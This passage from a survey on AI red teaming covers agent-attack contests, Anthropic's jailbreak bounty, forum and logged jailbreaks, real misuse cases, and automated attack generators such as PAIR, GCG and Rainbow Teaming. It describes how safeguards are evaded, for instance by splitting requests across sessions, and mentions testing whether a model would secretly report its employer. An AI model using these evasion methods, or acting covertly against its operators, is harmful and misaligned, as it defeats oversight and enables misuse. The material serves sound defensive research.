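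The Arena's 2025 competition shows how the rules affect the prompts. It ran from 8 March to 6 April and tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases and payment systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. For example, they might try to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. The paper's headline rate is 12.7% because it counts successes per session, and a session can contain several attempts.

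The contest offered $171,800 in prizes for the total number of breaks, for speed, and for being first to break a target. Paying for quantity encourages entrants to reuse whatever works, and the researchers found many clusters of nearly identical attacks. One template, into which an entrant could insert almost any request, worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Similarity alone can't show whether entrants copied one another or reused their own text, but either way the contest produced far fewer distinct ideas than successful attacks. Prizes for a first break should encourage more original attacks, but they also favour the attacks that are quickest to find.

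The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the competition, when entrants had already had weeks to learn which attacks worked. The organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

An automated judge made the initial decisions, and entrants could appeal to experts at the UK AI Security Institute. Appeals probably corrected only wrongly rejected breaks, since entrants had no reason to challenge breaks that the judge had wrongly accepted. The researchers filtered the attacks with a stricter judge before reusing them.

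They then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks, taking up to five for each pairing of a scenario and a model. A single query broke most models in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and 10 to 100 queries broke nearly all of them in nearly every scenario. For models that had been in the contest, these figures are partly a result of choosing attacks that had already worked on those models. But the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't taken part, so the attacks exposed weaknesses that different models share.

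Sponsors influence what entrants attack, so the supply of contest prompts follows their current concerns. The UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported the 2025 contest. Gray Swan has since held repeated contests on indirect prompt injections, which reach an agent through material it reads, such as a web page. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, the developer of Beam, is sponsoring a three-week bounty on the same problem with other AI companies. This focus is sensible because indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in the 2025 contest, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

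### What a failed bounty was worth

A case at Anthropic shows what one can and can't learn when many motivated people fail to break a system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. To test a prototype, they launched a bug bounty and invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, experienced testers and newcomers. About 183 actively participated. The team told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

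None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when the team required only half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When the team required full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and no tester got more than six across all their reports. Many of the better scores also looked weak on inspection, because testers had mostly reworded questions until they seemed harmless or asked for very long answers that happened to match the scoring guide.

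One report did seem to succeed, but only because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The researchers didn't count this as a weakness of the classifiers. That is fair if the claim is only about the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the same error, so the system under test failed.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. An update to its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method the company considered borderline.

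| | Bug bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after hearing which answers had passed | Automatic grading |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
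| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

How much, then, had the bounty's null result been worth? The demonstration offers a rough way to estimate this. It produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If the bounty's testers had found such jailbreaks at the same constant rate, the chance that they would find none in 4,720 hours was

$$e^{-4720/3700} \approx 0.28$$

If the system was as weak as the one in the demonstration, the bounty had about a 72% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Its failure to find one favoured "no universal jailbreak" by a factor of about 3.6, which should have moved someone from even odds to about 78% confidence that there was none. Uncertainty about the bounty's hours alone means this factor could be anywhere between 2.4 and 7.4, and the rate is also very uncertain because it was estimated from one success.

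The two results are compatible. By the rule of three, 4,720 hours without a success limits the rate of discovery to less than about one per 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a 3,700-hour demonstration would be expected to produce two universal jailbreaks. The demonstration therefore contradicted only the stronger conclusion that no such jailbreak existed. A limit of 1,600 hours isn't much protection for a popular product, since 339 volunteers together spent more than twice that in a week.

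This calculation treats an hour in the bounty as equal to an hour in the demonstration, but the two weren't equivalent. The bounty's testers averaged about 26 hours each and the demonstration's 11, and all four complete successes came in the demonstration's last two days, which suggests that people were learning as they went. The classifiers had probably changed too. The bounty tested a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for Anthropic to realistically release it, and the company had since developed a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The bounty may therefore have been good evidence about the prototype but not about a system that people would use.

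The demonstration was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Anthropic notes that participants had a program to tell them whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in practice it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. So the results are decent evidence that the classifiers made attacks much more laborious.

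Some critics thought the target was wrong. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks, because a method that answers some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The researchers reasoned that an untrained attacker needs help with every step of a long process. If such a person had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. This is a good argument about beginners, but it is much weaker for a trained chemist stuck on one step. Sharma and colleagues describe their version of the calculation as illustrative only.

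*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later paper from Anthropic, reports two classes of attack that could evade the earlier classifiers and presents a replacement. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody got the new system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. Taken alone, this is a weaker null result than the first bounty's, because it is consistent with a discovery rate as high as about one per 570 hours.

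### What commissioned testers miss, and what they add

Some gaps arise because testers don't think of a type of harm, as when hundreds of crowdworkers overlooked malicious code. Organisers' blind spots are harder to notice because they limit every tester. Drawing on 26 interviews and three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that members of the public usually get to test only finished systems. They also ask who decides what counts as bad behaviour. In practice it is often the company whose product is under test. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning protection for show.

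Language and culture also limit what testers find. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well from English-only safety training. But these languages all have plenty of text online, and the team says it still needs to investigate rarer ones. Translating prompts isn't enough, because an insult or political rumour that is dangerous in one country may mean nothing in another.

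The work can also be tiring and upsetting. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged workers to choose topics they could tolerate, and the workers reported few negative emotions. But this freedom to choose may help explain why child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the rarer subjects in the data. Limited budgets also make long attacks rarer. DeepMind's testers spent about 12 minutes per conversation on average, so their results provide little evidence about what someone could achieve by working on one target for a month.

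Despite these problems, experts can do two things that are hard to replace. The first is judging the details of dangerous answers. Ganguli and colleagues admit that they didn't know whether their workers could tell if instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine would work. Language models can recognise hate speech fairly well, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. They asked specialists to assess answers that neither the team nor a model could evaluate. Without specialists, testers may count confident nonsense as a serious failure, or miss a short, correct answer that gives an attacker the one missing step. They may even be wrong about which requests are harmful.

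Experts can also construct situations that no conversation log contains. A model that hasn't been released has no users yet, and the worst misuse may be too rare or too well hidden to appear in a sample. Microsoft's team, for example, wondered whether criminals could use a new model to run telephone scams. They built a working prototype of an automated scammer by jailbreaking the model, giving it information about persuasion techniques, and connecting it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs. Programs can produce many variations on such a scenario once it exists, but in this case people who knew how scams work had to think of it and put the parts together. The prototype showed that such a scammer could be built, but not how many criminals would try this or how many victims would believe it.

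## Attack attempts collected from real users

Unlike commissioned testers, ordinary users attack chatbots for their own reasons, such as getting an erotic story or committing fraud. Researchers can find these attempts on forums where users post jailbreaks and in public datasets of conversations. AI developers can also search their own services' private logs.

### Jailbreaks posted on forums

For a 2023 study, Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They relied mostly on users' own labels, counting a prompt as a jailbreak if its author had tagged it as one or posted it somewhere devoted to jailbreaks. This gave 1,405 jailbreaks. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, so jailbreaks seem easy to recognise once posted.

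The researchers didn't ask the posters for consent, but they reported results only in aggregate and didn't try to identify anyone. Because the material was public, their ethics board didn't consider the project human-subjects research. This reasoning is weaker for Discord's invitation-only groups.

The team grouped near-duplicate prompts into 131 families by measuring how many characters differed between each pair. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% shared only one, but 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days, including one that posted 36 in 250 days.

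People are more likely to post a jailbreak that worked or amused them than one that failed. The success rate of posted jailbreaks can therefore greatly overstate how often users succeed. Suppose that 5% of attempts work, and that users post 40% of those and 1% of the failures. Then

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{posted}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.68$$

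These numbers are made up, but the result is close to the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues measured on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. A study could therefore report a figure like theirs even if users fail 19 times out of 20.

Some sites add a further filter. JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024, briefly vetted each submission and let users vote on whether it worked. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), it put the prompts with the most net votes at the top of its page. But popularity wasn't a very good guide to strength. Shen and colleagues tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families and found that they succeeded 64.4% of the time, almost as often as the famous ones.

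After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023, the obscure jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often than the famous ones (16.2% against 10.3%), and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. The new version also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when they came inside jailbreaks that had stopped working. OpenAI had probably trained the model or a filter to recognise the jailbreaks themselves. A low success rate with well-known forum prompts may therefore show mainly that the developer had already seen those prompts.

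Researchers also use posted jailbreaks on tasks their writers didn't have in mind. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions about political lobbying, it answered 96.7% of them without jailbreaks but only 89.6% with them. One jailbreak, written for erotic role play, made the model refuse to draft campaign emails because the task didn't fit the character it was playing.

### Public conversation datasets

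Conversation datasets include what people type when they haven't been asked to attack anything and aren't trying to impress a forum. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the team could share their data. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

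Before release, software removed names, phone numbers and other personal details in at least ten languages. The team also replaced each internet address with a code and a rough location. Researchers can use the codes to link conversations that probably come from the same person, which helps them count attackers but makes the data less anonymous. Users can withdraw later, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) notes that the latest version leaves out some who asked to.

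Finding hostile attempts among a million conversations requires a program, and different programs flag different messages. Zhao and colleagues used Detoxify, which flagged 8.12% of users' messages as toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 6.05%. Only 3.73% of messages triggered both. When the team checked messages that only one program had flagged, most were toxic, so each program had missed many toxic messages.

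The overlap gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Detoxify caught 62% of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. If it also caught 62% of all toxic messages, the true share is

$$\frac{8.12\%}{0.62} \approx 13\%$$

The two programs together flagged 10.46%, so they would have missed about a fifth of the toxic messages. The true share missed is probably larger, because messages that are easy for one program to detect tend to be easy for the other.

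Toxicity is also a poor measure of hostile intent. Of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, while a polite request for help with a pathogen might trigger neither program. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the *ToxicChat* benchmark from real queries to an open-source chatbot, partly because existing detectors had been trained on social media posts. Models trained on the older social media datasets did poorly on the chatbot queries.

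*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) mined conversation logs for attack ideas. The researchers took single-message conversations that OpenAI's tool had flagged in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public set of a million conversations. They sent the prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 that produced a harmful reply. They read about 200 of these, defined 35 tactics, and had GPT-4 search the whole set for those tactics and new ones. It found 105,438 uses. A program then removed duplicates by grouping tactics with similar definitions, which left 5,688 clusters. In one cluster, the tactic is to put a content warning before the harmful text.

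The same procedure yielded 510 clusters from 666 forum jailbreaks and 66 from 500 prompts in an older safety-training dataset. The team concluded that the logs were the richest source, but the logs were also by far the largest. The forum jailbreaks had more clusters per prompt than the logs (0.77 against 0.34), although this comparison favours small collections, since new tactics become rarer as a collection grows.

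The logs probably don't contain every trick that users try. WildChat yielded 3,903 clusters of tricks and LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526, but only about 740 seem to occur in both. GPT-4 may have made this overlap look smaller than it is by describing the same trick in different ways.

The team then had language models combine users' tactics into new attacks. Against GPT-4, these worked 79.9% of the time, about as often as attacks from PAIR (78.6%), a method in which a language model writes and revises the attacks itself. Users' tactics seem to have mainly added variety. The new method scored 60.1% on a measure of finding several different attacks for the same request, compared with 44.9% for PAIR.

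### Developers' private logs

A developer can see far more than researchers can, including which accounts sent which messages. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says its investigators learn of suspicious activity from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They then review what the person did, try to work out who is responsible, and ban the accounts.

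Rules on consent depend on the purpose. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI project that used language models to search old conversations for mistakes by the company's own models. The project included only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the published examples paraphrase the conversations. Misuse investigations, however, can't sensibly require the suspect's permission. Anthropic also hides identities to different degrees in its published reports, removing them all from one statistical study but giving some hackers' online aliases in its case reports.

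Investigators usually count people or groups, because a single operation can involve thousands of messages and several accounts. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links nine accounts to a Russian team building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work, so someone who checked one at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

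The labels are also more detailed than "toxic" or "jailbreak". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) summarises the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each summary to hacking techniques in a standard catalogue and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. Claude graded the users' technical skill.

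### How common, skilled and successful real attempts are

Estimates of how common attacks are depend heavily on the service and on what counts as an attack. In WildChat, the seven most prominent jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times, so fewer than 1% of conversations contained one. At most 1,297 users, or 0.6% of internet addresses, tried them. Many were exact copies of prompts circulating online. These figures may be too high for commercial products, because anonymous public services typically attract more jailbreak attempts, according to *JailbreakHunter* (2024).

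*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million conversations from six datasets, two of them from hacker-convention contests. It counted 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones, together 5% of the total. But it classed a conversation as a jailbreak attempt whenever a program scored the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if the replies were toxic too. This definition counts a user who swears at a chatbot and gets a polite answer as a failed jailbreak, and misses a user who calmly obtains instructions for a poison.

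The main finding of Creo and colleagues was that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations by measures such as vocabulary and readability. They infer that users have reached a practical limit on sophistication. They acknowledge that their data show only what users tried during the period, but their inference is still a big one to draw from toxic conversations, many of which probably involved no trick. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that users themselves called jailbreaks. These were on average one and a half times as long as ordinary posted prompts, and they tended to get longer when OpenAI updated its models.

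Success rates for real attempts also depend on how researchers define success. Zhao and colleagues counted a WildChat jailbreak as successful if either of two toxicity detectors flagged the reply. The rates ranged from 16% for "Do Anything Now" to 71% for one of the less common prompts. The detectors may account for part of this gap. People can use "Do Anything Now" to ask for almost anything, while several of the other prompts are for erotic writing, which the detectors flag easily.

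Users who find a jailbreak that works also tend to reuse it. The most common erotic prompt succeeded 62% of the time, and its 211 users sent it about 18 times each. The 531 users of "Do Anything Now" sent it about four times each. The seven jailbreaks succeeded in 52% of all uses, but the average falls to 44% when each jailbreak is weighted by its number of users.

Developers' reports on serious misuse describe fewer clever prompts than one might expect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no new tactics in the cyber operations it covered. OpenAI's models consistently refused openly malicious requests. The attackers mostly made requests that looked innocent, then probably misused the answers elsewhere.

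Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28. The most dangerous users often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they used, but stood out because they had Claude carry out whole operations. Two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network, and those accounts had higher risk scores on average. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the team thinks better detection may explain part of this rise.

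Some attempts succeed only in part. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its goals and split the work across sessions so that no single conversation revealed the project. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The harm came from combining many answers, so a count of successful prompts would be a poor measure of it.

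### What the collections leave out

Private logs record nearly everything users send, but investigators mainly study what a detector or a tip brings to their attention. Guru and colleagues then selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so their sample probably contains too few people who used Claude briefly or concealed their plans well. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 misuse report aren't typical. An unselected sample of traffic avoids this selection bias but contains very few attacks.

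Misuse is sometimes detected by luck. The OpenAI project that Sheahan describes looked for conversations in which users became upset. It found one person who was having ChatGPT rewrite pleas for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The program flagged the conversation because the pleas sounded distressed, so it might have missed a scammer with a more cheerful script.

The users of public datasets also differ from the general population. Zhao and colleagues say that most WildChat users probably had links to the technology industry, because the chatbot was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People had also posted the address on several Reddit forums. Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid under their own names, so erotica could be overrepresented in the dataset. The consent notice presumably discouraged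 anyone planning a serious crime, which could have reduced the number of conversations about fraud.

Old conversations also reflect the models people were using, and about three-quarters of WildChat conversations were with GPT-3.5. Users who got an answer immediately had no reason to try anything cleverer, and those who were refused changed their prompts to suit that model. A newer model's resistance to these prompts is therefore weak evidence that it would resist the same users, who would adapt to it too. Researchers still depend on this material. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studies WildChat conversations that were already about two years old, though it leaves out those tagged as adversarial.

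Serious attackers are rare and can switch to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider operation also used models running on its own computers. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back to ChatGPT to have the reports edited.

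Criminals can also use other people's access. In another of Anthropic's cases, a hacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the activity came through a victim's account. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reports on decoy AI servers that the security company set up online to attract attackers. Some attackers tried to take over the servers to run their own AI agents, in one case against a live website. An attack that runs on a hijacked private server may leave no trace in any developer's logs.

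### The argument from real attackers' behaviour

Despite these gaps, many security specialists give extra weight to what attackers have actually done. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Testing should reduce the harm that a system's actual attackers will cause.
2. Records of real attempts show what those attackers do.
3. Attackers prefer the cheapest method that works, so their past methods are a good guide to their future ones.
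4. Researchers' attacks often require access, effort or mathematics that real attackers don't use.
5. So a failure on a real attempt deserves more weight than a failure on a researcher's attack.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence for this view, and predates the current wave of chatbots. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would affect a model's output, and calculating one exactly requires access to the model's internals. Many academic attacks use gradients, but the team found no sign of them in a public database of AI incidents. They also obtained data from a company whose model detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the model gave uncertain results for about 9,000 sites. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the team found decades-old evasion tricks in a small subset of the rest.

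Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers then reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning systems and found that only three reported a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academics often study models in isolation, although companies use them inside larger systems.

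This is a good argument for fixing simple, common attacks first, because a log of an ordinary user succeeding with a copied prompt proves that such a user can find it. But the general conclusion is too strong, and Apruzzese and colleagues don't go that far. They call the academic findings significant and admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

Reducing harm means preventing rare, very damaging attacks as well as common ones, and a sample of logs can easily miss the rare ones. Suppose that one conversation in 100 million is a competent attempt to build a biological weapon. A random sample of a million conversations would have only a 1% chance of containing one, although a service with a billion conversations a month would receive about ten. There may be no serious attempts to log until models can help with such a project. Anthropic says that its 2025 models, such as Claude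 Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Logs from those models are therefore a poor guide to what skilled biologists would ask a model that could help them.

Records also tend to leave out attacks that worked well enough to go unnoticed. The phishing study has this problem because its sample contained only websites the detector was uncertain about. If someone had used gradients to build a page that the detector confidently accepted as safe, it wouldn't have been in the sample. The study therefore can't show that sophisticated attacks are rare, although it does show that old tricks still cause trouble.

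Attackers generally prefer easy methods, but which methods are easy changes over time. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had Claude carry out much of a hacking campaign by itself. By September 2026, the company had seen this approach in every class of attacker it investigated, and free software made much of the setup available to anyone. Someone relying on a log from early 2025 would have thought such attacks unusual. Defences also change which methods are easiest, since attackers have to try something else once a developer blocks the easy ones.

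Finally, a researcher's attack can reveal a weakness that criminals could exploit by another method. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the point about gradients by considering an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best, with no access to the model's internals. Anthropic has since described a Russian espionage group that ran a similar automated search without needing gradients. The group set up AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and, if they could, to keep rebuilding it until it went undetected.

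## Attacks generated by programs

A program can write and test thousands of attacks in the time a person needs for a few. The attacks it writes depend on choices people make in advance, such as the goal it optimises for, the judge that scores the responses and the material it starts from. Most of the biases in machine-written prompts come from these choices.

### The common loop

Nearly all these programs repeatedly propose a prompt, run it on the target system, score the response, and use the score to decide what to keep or change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) identifies this loop in gradient methods, reinforcement learning, other kinds of search, and human red teaming. A pupil who rewords a question after the school's tutoring program refuses it is doing the same thing more slowly.

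*AutoRed* writes the goal as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $p$ is the target, $y$ is one of its possible responses, and $R$ is a score for how harmful the response is. In practice a judge assigns $R$, so the program looks for prompts whose responses the judge scores highly. How many of those responses are actually harmful depends on how accurate the judge is.

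### Writing, searching and revising

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early system, now mainly of historical interest. The system used DeepMind's Gopher model to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Given only a one-line instruction to list questions, Gopher wrote 500,000, and 3.7% of them got an offensive reply. This first stage samples likely questions from the model without optimising anything.

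The team then put some of the successful questions into the instruction as examples, trained the model to imitate them, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model directly for getting offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because chatbots answer badly when asked what they would do if nobody could see them, and the training rewarded such questions.

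Gradient search became prominent in 2023 with a method called GCG. GCG adds a string of characters to a base request and uses the model's gradients to estimate which substitutions in the string would make a compliant reply more likely. It originally needed access to the model's weights, though later versions work from outputs alone. Testers still use gradients to check whether a defence withstands an attacker with full access to the model.

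PAIR and the similar TAP, also from 2023, don't need gradients because the attacker model uses the target's responses to revise its attempts. Both methods optimise success on one base request at a time, so their objective doesn't reward finding a second successful attack on the same request.

Newer versions also revise the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, since an attack that works once may have succeeded by chance. They looked for pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates. A model read these pairs and wrote additions to the attacker's instructions, and the team kept the addition that worked best. This improved the attacks more than the same procedure with a single trial per attack.

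### An archive of different attacks

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming*, presented in 2024 a way to search for many different attacks at once. Their program keeps a grid, called an archive, and tries to fill every cell with the strongest prompt of its kind. It works as follows:

1. Draw a grid with a row for each risk category and a column for each attack style. Each cell holds at most one prompt. Generate some prompts to start with.
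2. Pick a prompt $x$ from the grid at random.
3. Pick a different cell $z$ to improve, favouring cells with low scores.
4. Have a language model rewrite $x$ to fit the risk category of $z$, and then its attack style.
5. If the new prompt $x'$ is too similar to $x$, discard it and return to step 2.
6. Send $x'$ to the target.
7. If $z$ is empty, store $x'$ there. Otherwise, have a judge compare the target's responses to $x'$ and to the prompt already in $z$, and keep the prompt that got the more unsafe response.
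8. Update the score of $z$ and return to step 2.

The score $F(z)$ is the probability, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard, that the response in that cell is unsafe. The program uses it only to decide where to work next:

$$P(z) \propto e^{-F(z)/t}$$

The team set $t$ to 0.1, which strongly favours weak cells. (The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign, but its text makes clear that low scores should come up more often.)

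Suppose that a small archive has these invented scores:

| | Role play | Misspellings | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Fraud and scams | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cybercrime | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The program has a 63% chance of choosing to work on misspelled fraud prompts, which have the lowest score. Suppose it draws the role-play prompt about criminal planning as the starting point. The language model changes the subject to fraud and then adds misspellings. If the judge finds the new response more unsafe than the old one and the cell's score rises to 0.7, the chance of choosing that cell again falls to about 1%. The program then works mostly on cybercrime prompts in slang.

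The program did better when it started from a prompt in another cell than when it wrote every prompt from scratch or reworked each cell's prompt separately, because a trick that works for burglary may need only small changes to work for fraud.

The real archive had ten categories and ten styles. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of its prompts got unsafe responses from two of Meta's Llama models. That rate covers only the 100 prompts kept from at least 32,000 candidates, so it is weak evidence of how often a typical attack works.

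A full grid doesn't guarantee variety, because the same text can fit several cells. Without the similarity check in step 5, the program reused whatever text worked. The success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of how much wording the prompts shared also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79.

Archive search is still in use. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests a defence with six attackers that adapt to what the defended agent does, one of which uses archive search. That attacker gets a fixed number of runs against the agent for each task.

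### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

An attacker trained only to succeed has no reason to vary its prompts. Suppose it writes prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and that $x$ succeeds with probability $s(x)$. Its expected success rate is

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,s(x)$$

This can't exceed the success rate of the best single prompt, and the attacker reaches that maximum by writing the best prompt every time. Researchers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, as Perez and colleagues did. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy becomes

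$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}$$

If the original model is equally likely to write two prompts with success rates of 50% and 40%, the trained attacker writes the better one 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta$ is 0.01. A small difference in success rate can therefore make the attacker almost never write a prompt that works nearly as well and may expose a different weakness.

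Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the point in the loop where this narrowing begins. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests and received 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The training method compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The four successes get the same score whether they are copies of one attack or four different attacks.

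Tava compared training an attacker against a fixed target with training both together. After 12 rounds of attacker training, the attacks kept only 50% of their original spread against the fixed target, compared with 89% when the target was learning too. Training the target therefore seems to have delayed the narrowing, rather than caused it by teaching the target to refuse most attacks. Attacks resembling earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures, so the attacker benefited from repetition. Each version of the experiment ran only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

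### Rewards for novelty

Since 2024, researchers have tried to prevent this by also rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones, but difference is hard to measure. The usual method converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close two lists are. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *CoFiBreak* that this mostly measures topic. In one test, prompts with the same harmful request had an average similarity of 0.72 when they used the same strategy and 0.65 when they used different ones. Prompts with the same strategy but different requests scored only 0.35. An attacker could therefore earn a large novelty reward by reusing the same strategy with a different request.

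Song and colleagues remove the information about the request before measuring similarity. They also separately reward strategies that are rare among the attacker's other attempts. An attack earns either bonus only if it's reasonably effective, since otherwise the attacker could be rewarded for text that is new but meaningless. Their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest rival methods. On the small Llama model used in training, it succeeded on 98.8% of requests from a standard benchmark, given ten attempts at each.

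Rewarding novelty can have drawbacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a reward for diversity slightly reduced success on familiar kinds of request and improved it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, it also made training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Agents that build whole scenarios

Testing for some failures requires a simulated situation as well as a prompt. To find out whether a model would secretly report its employer to the authorities, a tester needs a fictional employer, a job, some documents and a way for the model to send emails. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that builds such situations automatically.

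In Petri, a researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. A language model called the auditor then plays everyone and everything except the target. It can write the target's system instructions, send messages as a user, and invent tools and their results. If an approach fails, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception, and researchers read the most worrying cases. The auditor adapts to the target's replies, but the judge gives scores only at the end, so the auditor has less opportunity than a trained attacker to exploit the judge.

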